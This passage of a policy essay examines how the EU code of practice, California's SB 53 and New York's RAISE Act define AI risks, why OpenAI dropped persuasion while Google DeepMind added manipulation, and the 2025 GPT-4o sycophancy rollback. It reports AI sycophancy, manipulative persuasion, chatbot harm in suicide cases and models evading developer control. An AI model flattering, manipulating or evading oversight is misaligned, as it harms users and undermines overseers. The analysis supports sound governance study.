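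They answered the first of those questions themselves a month later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), by publishing the considerations they had used. Some came from the Act. Others concerned the harm itself: how fast it arrives, whether it sets off further harms, whether people can reverse it, and whether a few actors can cause it. The remaining three were practical:

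- whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk
- whether the company that makes the model can meaningfully assess it, using methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop
- whether earlier work has shown that people can assess at least some aspects of it

The last two amount to the measurability hypothesis, stated by the people who chose the list. The first resembles the salience hypothesis, since risks discussed often in earlier documents are more likely to enter the next one. The drafters weighed these considerations without requiring every risk to satisfy them, and discrimination was still on the list afterward. Researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years, so difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for what happened next.

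In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list with other risks to fundamental rights. A company would consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but would have to take it further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters acknowledged that these risks were serious but said they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. British officials had given much the same reason for leaving bias off the Bletchley agenda.

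The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, examined that explanation law by law in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, not to the models inside them. For example, a small firm might build a recruitment tool on a large company's model, and the model might mark down applicants who write in a certain dialect. The firm must reduce the risks it can reasonably address through its own design, but it can't retrain the model. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and only in their role as platforms or search engines. The digital markets law doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights at all.

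CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood it better. This shows that discrimination can grow with capability, which is the link the drafters were looking for, though one finding about one dialect isn't enough to establish how bias changes as models improve.

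Under the draft, a company had to define levels of risk, including one it would not accept, for each required risk but not for the optional ones. Outside assessors only had to examine the risks the company had selected, so an assessor who thought the company had overlooked discrimination had no duty to raise it.

### Who pressed for what

The lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected within two weeks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'*, reports that they and the minister who had negotiated for the member states wrote to the Commission that the new hierarchy of risks contradicted the Act. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the seven members of the European Parliament who signed had all led negotiations for the Parliament or one of its political groups, as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs.

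The lawmakers warned that voluntary testing could let AI companies with extreme political positions distort European elections. This was not their strongest example, because manipulation was still on the required list. One of the lawmakers, Brando Benifei, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have contributed to the weaker text. That is a suspicion, and the drafters' published reasons were legal.

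Civil society groups protested in their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that measures against child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images had also become voluntary in the draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute's director compared general-purpose models to car engines, arguing that regulators set safety standards for the engine and don't leave every carmaker to find the faults separately.

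Companies mostly thought the list was still too long or too vague. On April 8, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Deutscher Bundestag, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Microsoft asked the drafters to make harmful manipulation optional as well. It argued that manipulation depends on how a product uses a model, which makes it "especially difficult to measure at the model level", and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

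Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the draft, objected that the four selected risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve digital industry associations called the draft an encouraging step but said it still required too much reporting.

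The drafters kept manipulation on the required list, although Microsoft's two main arguments against it closely matched the case for demoting discrimination. Other laws covered part of both harms, and the link between each harm and advanced capabilities was open to dispute. Manipulation was arguably harder to measure than discrimination. The drafters may have thought that a model's persuasiveness increases more clearly with its general ability than its bias does. That would be a reasonable distinction, but it makes the overlap with other laws seem less decisive than the drafters suggested.

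These papers don't show who persuaded the drafters. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and the survey on the first draft drew another 354. In its two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, published in February 2025, Microsoft asked the drafters to limit companies' duties to what they can do with the model itself, and the third draft moved in that direction a month later. But the paper doesn't mention discrimination, and the timing is only weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the change.

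### Four specified risks and a duty to find others

The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about two months later than planned. The safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, name four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

- **CBRN:** making attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials easier or more damaging
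- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on power or water systems
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions

The code separately requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, which was previously optional. This was a partial victory for the critics. A company first lists the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the code's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, concentration of power, the environment and sexual abuse images. It must also consider what it learns from monitoring its released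 models, from serious incidents and near misses, and from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the code.

The company then analyses each risk on the list and decides which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk before proceeding.

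For the four specified risks, the code says a company must set measurable levels based on what the model can do. For a risk the company has found itself, it may use other criteria if such levels don't suit. A harm that nobody can reduce to a test score can therefore still count under the code, though not under OpenAI's five criteria.

The harder obstacle is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a company's monitoring shows that heavy users of its chatbot are becoming isolated from friends and family. Public mental health is among the code's examples, so the company puts the problem on its initial list. But if users of older and much weaker chatbots show the same pattern, the company can argue that the harm is not specific to the most advanced models and assess it no further. That argument doesn't depend on how many people are affected. A different company could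 argue that long memory and a convincing voice make the harm much worse and are themselves advanced capabilities. The code initially leaves that judgement to the company.

Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the final text as a compromise that gave a "first level of protection", but worried about how it would work in practice.

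OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The legal duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have announced finding a fifth systemic risk, and the Commission doesn't appear to have publicly ordered anyone to add one.

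The visible activity concerns the four specified risks. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed forecasting and manipulation. Outside researchers have adopted the same categories, though they are not obliged to. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public index that grades 18 models on the four risks, using 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 existing tests. They concede that some harms may be weakly represented or missing.

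Emmerson and colleagues' results give Microsoft's complaint some support. They reworded each test item and asked a person whether it still tested the same harm. The reworded items did so least consistently for manipulation. Manipulation was also the worst category for Anthropic, the highest-ranked company, which scored about 60 out of 100 on it, compared with 86 for CBRN weapons. The weaker tests make that gap less certain, but they don't make manipulation unmeasurable.

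The lack of a fifth risk is not strong evidence that companies have ignored their duty. They send their full risk reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public therefore couldn't distinguish a company that found another risk and reported it privately from one that wrote one paragraph on each of the code's examples and dismissed them all.

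*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adds gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk to the three risks that companies typically test for (CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control). Chin classifies the weapons risk as linear, with one model, one malicious user and a direct path to harm. Other risks involve feedback between many parties or arise from the effects of other harms, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability. A company looking only for direct paths would miss these risks.

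### California's definition

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident", and the model must cause it by one of three routes:

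- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in a similar form. It also excludes harm that other software caused in combination with the model, if the model did not contribute materially.

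These routes closely follow the three examples in President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, but its categories survived in state law. The only substantial addition is a reference to crimes such as murder and theft, which would cover, for example, an AI agent that defrauds people on its own initiative. SB 53 has no route for manipulation, discrimination or economic disruption.

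### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a different definition in June 2025. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either CBRN weapons or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention, but it did not have to come from a single incident.

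Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027. The amendments replaced New York's definition with California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people, the three routes and the single-incident requirement. New York kept some stricter rules, including a 72-hour deadline for companies to report a serious safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days.

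A single definition is simpler for companies than two. The change broadened the definition by halving the number of victims needed and adding evasion of control, but narrowed it by making it harder to count deaths that happen separately.

### Many deaths in separate incidents

Suppose a model gives expert help to 40 unconnected people. Each makes a small amount of a chemical weapon and kills three people, in different towns over a year. The model has contributed to 120 deaths through a route that both states list.

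The total is more than twice California's threshold, but no single attack comes near it. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the 120 deaths don't amount to a catastrophe. The same is true under New York's amended act. Under the version the legislature passed in June, 120 deaths from chemical weapons would have exceeded the threshold of 100, and the definition didn't require them to come from a single incident. A lawyer could argue that the release of a defective model was the single incident and the 40 attacks were its results, but that would be a generous reading of "incident", and no court has ruled on it.

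The gap matters less in this example than it appears, because the law covers risk as well as results. A model that can help someone kill three people with a chemical weapon might well help a more ambitious attacker kill 60. If that is foreseeable, the company already has to address that risk, and the same safeguards would probably stop many of the smaller attacks.

Now suppose that the 120 people died because a model encouraged them, one at a time, to take their own lives. There is no larger version of this event for the company to prevent. Because the deaths happen separately, they cannot meet the single-incident test, and most would not fit any of the three routes either. Removing the words "single incident" from SB 53 would therefore not be enough for the definition to cover them.

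Both sets of rules make some smaller harms reportable. In California, a company must report a loss of control that causes even one death or injury. The AI Act counts any death that an AI system directly or indirectly causes as a serious incident, and the code requires companies to use such incidents when they look for new systemic risks. The code also sets no minimum death toll. In Europe, the 120 suicides could at least start an inquiry into public mental health, though the harm would still have to be specific to advanced capabilities.

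### Certainty and the cost of a fixed list

A company can't prepare tests for a danger that the law doesn't name, and a regulator will struggle to fine the company for failing to foresee it. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, welcomed the final code as a chance for legal certainty but complained that its testing duties were very broad and vaguely worded. The duty to look for other risks is open to the same complaint. A short list with numbers also makes it possible to compare companies and gives a court something definite to apply.

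Legal lists also have the advantage of limiting what companies can drop. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken nuclear weapons off their main lists, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI has dropped persuasion. The code requires its signatories to assess all of these, and SB 53 covers all but persuasion. The states' threshold of 50 victims is also far below the one in OpenAI's main framework. OpenAI uses the states' threshold only in its separate compliance document of May 2026.

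The drawback of fixing the list in law is that it can't change until legislators notice a new danger and agree on it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's decision to copy California shows how quickly one state's wording can become a standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the European chapter may also shape what people elsewhere expect of AI developers.

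Europe's combination of a fixed minimum and an open search is the better design, because it gives companies definite duties without treating the list as complete. But it depends on someone outside the companies checking the search. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office was ready for this. In a statement published with the final text, they called for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for a foresight unit, because the Office's few technical staff were always working to urgent deadlines and it was "nobody's job" to watch for what was coming.

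## Persuasion: removed by OpenAI, added by Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a closely related danger, harmful manipulation, to its own. The two companies make similar chatbots and could read the same research, so they probably differ in how they decide what belongs on a list.

Persuasion is a broader term than manipulation because it includes giving somebody good reasons. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that Google DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. OpenAI's old persuasion category covered any ability to change what people believe or do.

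### Where OpenAI sent persuasion

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in three other ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, would limit how much they help with manipulation. The company would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. It would also keep investigating misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shape public opinion. OpenAI did not add persuasion to its research categories, which include nuclear weapons and self-replication.

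None of these measures depends on how persuasive a model is. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a large enough gain in persuasiveness would have raised a model to High and held up its release. Since April 2025, the same gain has triggered nothing under OpenAI's framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also said it would stop assessing this risk before release.

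OpenAI had already measured persuasion for its 2024 GPT-4o system card. One study compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model's material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model Medium for persuasion. A second study tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78 percent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects had almost disappeared.

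These results gave little cause for alarm about GPT-4o. They also show that OpenAI could measure persuasion in a controlled experiment, which it could not do for some of the dangers it kept on its list.

### Objections to the removal

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow who works on AI ethics, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people under authoritarian governments.

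Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology was more concerned about the timing. She said it would be troubling if companies demoted risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them. Recent OpenAI models had reached Medium for persuasion, one level below High. But this doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to avoid a High rating, and GPT-4o's results were some way below High.

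Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also criticised the new framework, in his case because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was happy overall that the company had updated the document. His objection relates to persuasion only indirectly, because a customer might make a model more persuasive by, for instance, fine-tuning it on thousands of successful sales calls.

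An AI safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the removal. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. He also thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of AI helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. His point about amorphousness is convincing, because the same speech can be propaganda to one listener and sound advice to another.

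### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The company calls the framework's thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

| Version | Dangers covered | Treatment of manipulation |
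|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | None |
| 2.0, February 2025 | CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research, and a first approach to deceptive models | None |
| 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, AI research, and an exploratory approach to misalignment | One exploratory threshold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with misalignment and AI research combined | Same threshold, stronger recommended security |

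The absence from the first two versions is surprising because Google DeepMind employees had helped put persuasion and manipulation on the May 2023 list of nine capabilities.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if, through its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations identified as high-stakes. This must plausibly result in additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not quantify "severe".

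Because the threshold refers to interactions, it would not count a model's skill at writing 10,000 fake news stories for a propagandist, since the readers never talk to the model. The threshold is also in the framework's misuse section, so somebody has to be using the model to manipulate others. A chatbot that develops an unhealthy hold over its users without anyone intending it would not obviously qualify.

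*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains the addition as a way of putting Google DeepMind's research on manipulation into practice. The law may have been another reason. In July, the EU's code of practice had made harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must address, and Google had signed it. Version 3.0 of the framework also refers to managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term. This evidence is circumstantial, and the company does not cite the code as its reason. xAI, which had signed the code's safety chapter, also covers harmful manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), alongside CBRN and cybersecurity.

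Version 3.0 recommends only the second of its security levels for the weights of a highly manipulative model. Google DeepMind reasons that the harm would arrive relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly security would not be justified. Google DeepMind used these facts to decide how much protection a listed danger needs, but OpenAI considers much the same facts when deciding whether to list a danger at all, since its fifth criterion is whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

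Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raises the recommended security for manipulation, CBRN and cybersecurity to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It also introduces "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. There is one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for manipulation, although the company may add more. For now, a model that could help swindle a few thousand pensioners might not reach any of the framework's capability levels.

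### The threat model and the tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates two kinds of harm from manipulation. A process harm happens when a model bypasses someone's reasoning, whatever they end up doing. An outcome harm is what follows, such as lost money, injury, psychological damage or weaker democratic institutions. The framework covers only outcome harms. If a chatbot uses invented deadlines and flattery to pressure a man into buying a good insurance policy, it has manipulated him, but there may be no outcome harm.

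The company tests both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. To measure how often it tries, the company has the model talk to another chatbot that plays a user with a decision to make, and counts the manipulative tactics in the transcripts. In one version of the test, the model is told simply to help. In the other, it is told to win the user over and given a set of manipulative techniques it may use.

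Measuring how well a model persuades requires real people, so Google DeepMind recruited 610 participants in Britain through a paid research platform to test Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. The researchers also recorded whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition, because changing what someone does is a stronger result than changing how they rate their opinion.

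The chatbot beat the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models showed no statistically significant difference in how well they changed minds. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold, an earlier warning point below the critical level.

That conclusion is hard for outsiders to check because the report does not give the threshold for the alert. Flashcards are also a weak baseline, and a trained human caller might be a better comparison for a malicious campaign. A study of 610 people could easily miss a modest difference between two models, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the newer one was no more effective.

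King describes a larger programme of nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In some, researchers tested whether a model could influence simulated investment decisions, and in others whether it could change which dietary supplements people preferred. The model was least effective on health. Success in one field did not predict success in another, so a single manipulation score could mislead, and a company could test investment advice thoroughly yet learn little about elections. Google DeepMind has published the materials for running such studies and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

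Testing has continued with newer models. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment against the manipulation threshold is longer than those for CBRN or cybersecurity. But the part on safeguards against misuse has headings only for cybersecurity and CBRN.

Having a threshold for manipulation does not make a company's models refuse to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people of harmful things, including on radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without jailbreaking, even though Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main list.

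This is evidence that rules outside a capability list can work, as OpenAI had argued. The evidence is limited because Kowal and colleagues measured whether models would try to persuade, not whether anyone would believe them. Outside testers hired by Google DeepMind had tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts, focusing on extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. Different prompts probably account for much of the gap between the two sets of results.

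### How persuasive the models have become

The evidence has changed considerably since OpenAI's decision. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the main studies. A 2025 analysis pooling seven earlier experiments found AI about as persuasive as people on average, with large differences between models, topics and formats. In experiments published the same year, chatbots talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and shifted their views several times as much as typical political advertisements do.

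*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, made up of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They could choose their topics, do research beforehand, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems were still more persuasive. According to Tadepalli, they moved opinions about five points further than the debaters and canvassers did.

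The experts still lost after training against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. They matched it only when the researchers made it reply at human speed and in messages of human length. This suggests that the AI's main advantage was its ability to produce a lot of relevant information quickly, not a hidden psychological trick. In a final experiment, the AI raised almost three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

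The ability that makes a model's charity appeal persuasive also works for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and participants rated it as more informative when it argued for the theory.

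In the same study, later corrections reversed the false beliefs. When the researchers told models to use only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused. These results support handling persuasion through the model's behaviour, at least for companies that control access to their models. Refusals would do little against someone running a freely downloadable model that hasn't been trained to refuse.

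Tadepalli argues that despite the laboratory evidence, there is no sign of AI persuasion in the real world. One likely reason is that researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, while a political campaign has to get strangers to do so for ten minutes, and most people ignore campaigns. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to find.

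Persuasion may also happen without a campaign. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86 percent of participants in an Anthropic study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision. Following advice may be sensible, so the 86 percent figure doesn't measure harm. The failure to notice the influence is more worrying, because people can't correct for something they don't know about.

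### Manipulation returns to OpenAI for legal purposes

In May 2026, harmful manipulation appeared in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document it keeps to comply with the law. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike Google DeepMind's threshold, this definition would cover the propagandist's 10,000 fake stories. The requirement to address manipulation almost certainly comes from Europe, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it.

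The document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with descriptions and examples of what a model can do. Manipulation, the only other risk on its list, gets a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says "this risk tier" may change substantially, although no tier is defined. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing a method for manipulation.

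OpenAI also restates its 2025 position that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing models beforehand. Microsoft had argued much the same about the European code, which still calls for measurable levels for manipulation. OpenAI's document is only a public summary of what it gives the European authorities, so the missing tier doesn't prove that the company has broken the code. But a reader of the summary can't tell what level of manipulative ability would make OpenAI hold back a model.

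Persuasion therefore remains outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A legal list made the company write down a risk it had dropped, but there is little public evidence so far that the list has changed how the company tests for that risk.

### Which criterion persuasion failed

OpenAI has documented that it removed persuasion and where it now addresses the problem. It has not published an assessment of persuasion against each of its five criteria, so any account of which criterion led to the removal is an inference.

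OpenAI may have removed persuasion because the risk is hard to measure. The company's tests, like Google DeepMind's, produced usable numbers, but OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale is far from a catastrophe, and King's finding that results don't carry over between fields weakens the link further. In its 2026 governance document, OpenAI prefers monitoring to tests, which also supports this explanation, although it wrote the document a year after the decision. But measurability cannot be the whole explanation, because laboratory trials of biological weapons also use stand-ins, and OpenAI treats those as good enough.

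Persuasion is hard to fit under OpenAI's severity threshold partly because the threshold counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Suppose a chatbot talks to two million voters and 2 percent of them change their vote. Those 40,000 people could decide a close national election, but nobody has died and no one could put a dollar value on the result. Persuasion fits more easily under the definition in the nine capabilities paper, which also counted severe political disruption.

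Novelty seems less likely to have been the deciding factor. In 2021, OpenAI's baseline year, nobody could have given every voter in a country a private conversation with a champion debater for a few cents each, even though propaganda itself is old. This was less clear in April 2025 than it is now, because the strongest comparisons with human experts came later.

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable probably did more to exclude persuasion. Opinions usually change slowly, other people can argue back, and Costello and colleagues found that corrections work. But a stolen election may stand for years after the voters learn the truth. People may also resist having their beliefs corrected, and a sufficiently persuasive model could undermine correction by convincing them not to reconsider.

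Persuasion is also hard to separate from ordinary product use. Customers want a chatbot that explains things clearly, answers objections and knows the relevant facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that rapid access to facts was what made AI persuasive. A company could hardly remove that ability without making its product worse, so it has a commercial reason to avoid a persuasion threshold, as Etzioni suspected. There is no public evidence that this reason influenced OpenAI's decision.

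Overlap with ordinary use cannot explain the removal by itself either, because the skills behind cyberattacks also make a model a good programmer, and OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list. OpenAI could limit the most dangerous cybersecurity work to a small group of approved testers and leave other customers' programming largely unaffected. Persuasion cannot be separated this way, because anyone who asks a chatbot what to buy, believe or do next is already using the model's ability to persuade.

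## Chatbot dependence, self-harm and sexual images

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list and also had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that agreed with people too readily. The following winter, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce millions of sexualised images, thousands of which appeared to show children. Neither company had a threshold in its safety framework for the problem it faced.

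### The update that flattered people

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

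The fault was sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It said such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI had named over-reliance as an area for more study when it released GPT-4o a year earlier.

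The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also made several other changes. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

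Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It released the model because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". User approval was a poor check because the training had probably gone wrong by rewarding that same approval.

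OpenAI's Model Spec, to which the company had just assigned part of its work on persuasion, already had a rule against sycophancy. But no release test checked whether the model followed the rule, so it gave users little protection. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals were so clearly different from the ones it wanted.

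### Lawsuits, estimates and experiments

OpenAI's account shows that the model behaved badly for a few days, but not that anyone was harmed as a result. Claims of harm come mainly from lawsuits.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since he talked to ChatGPT for months. He died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot be to blame, although the case concerns the same underlying model. In November, plaintiffs in seven more California lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for suicides or for delusions and other psychological harm.

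In a post on helping people in crisis, OpenAI conceded that its protections needed to become more reliable in long conversations. It also said its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. These admissions make the families' accounts more plausible, but we can't tell from them whether a different answer would have saved a particular person.

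OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates how often such conversations happen. The Decoder, a technology news site, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. The table also gives the share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's hard test conversations, before and after OpenAI updated GPT-5.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Acceptable answers, before and after |
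|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. If the estimates are right, between 1.2 million and about 3 million people show at least one of these signs each week.

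The estimates may be wrong, as OpenAI itself stresses, because rare events are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary users would produce about 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimates also describe the people who use ChatGPT without measuring its effect on them. For example, someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour.

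The test scores are encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the tests itself. It chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a 9 percent failure rate on suicide doesn't mean that 9 percent of real conversations fail. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject, though they agreed about individual answers only 71 to 77 percent of the time. None of these scores measures whether users were better off afterwards.

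Two studies from 2025 come closer to measuring effects on users. In one, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation, and lonely people may simply have talked more.

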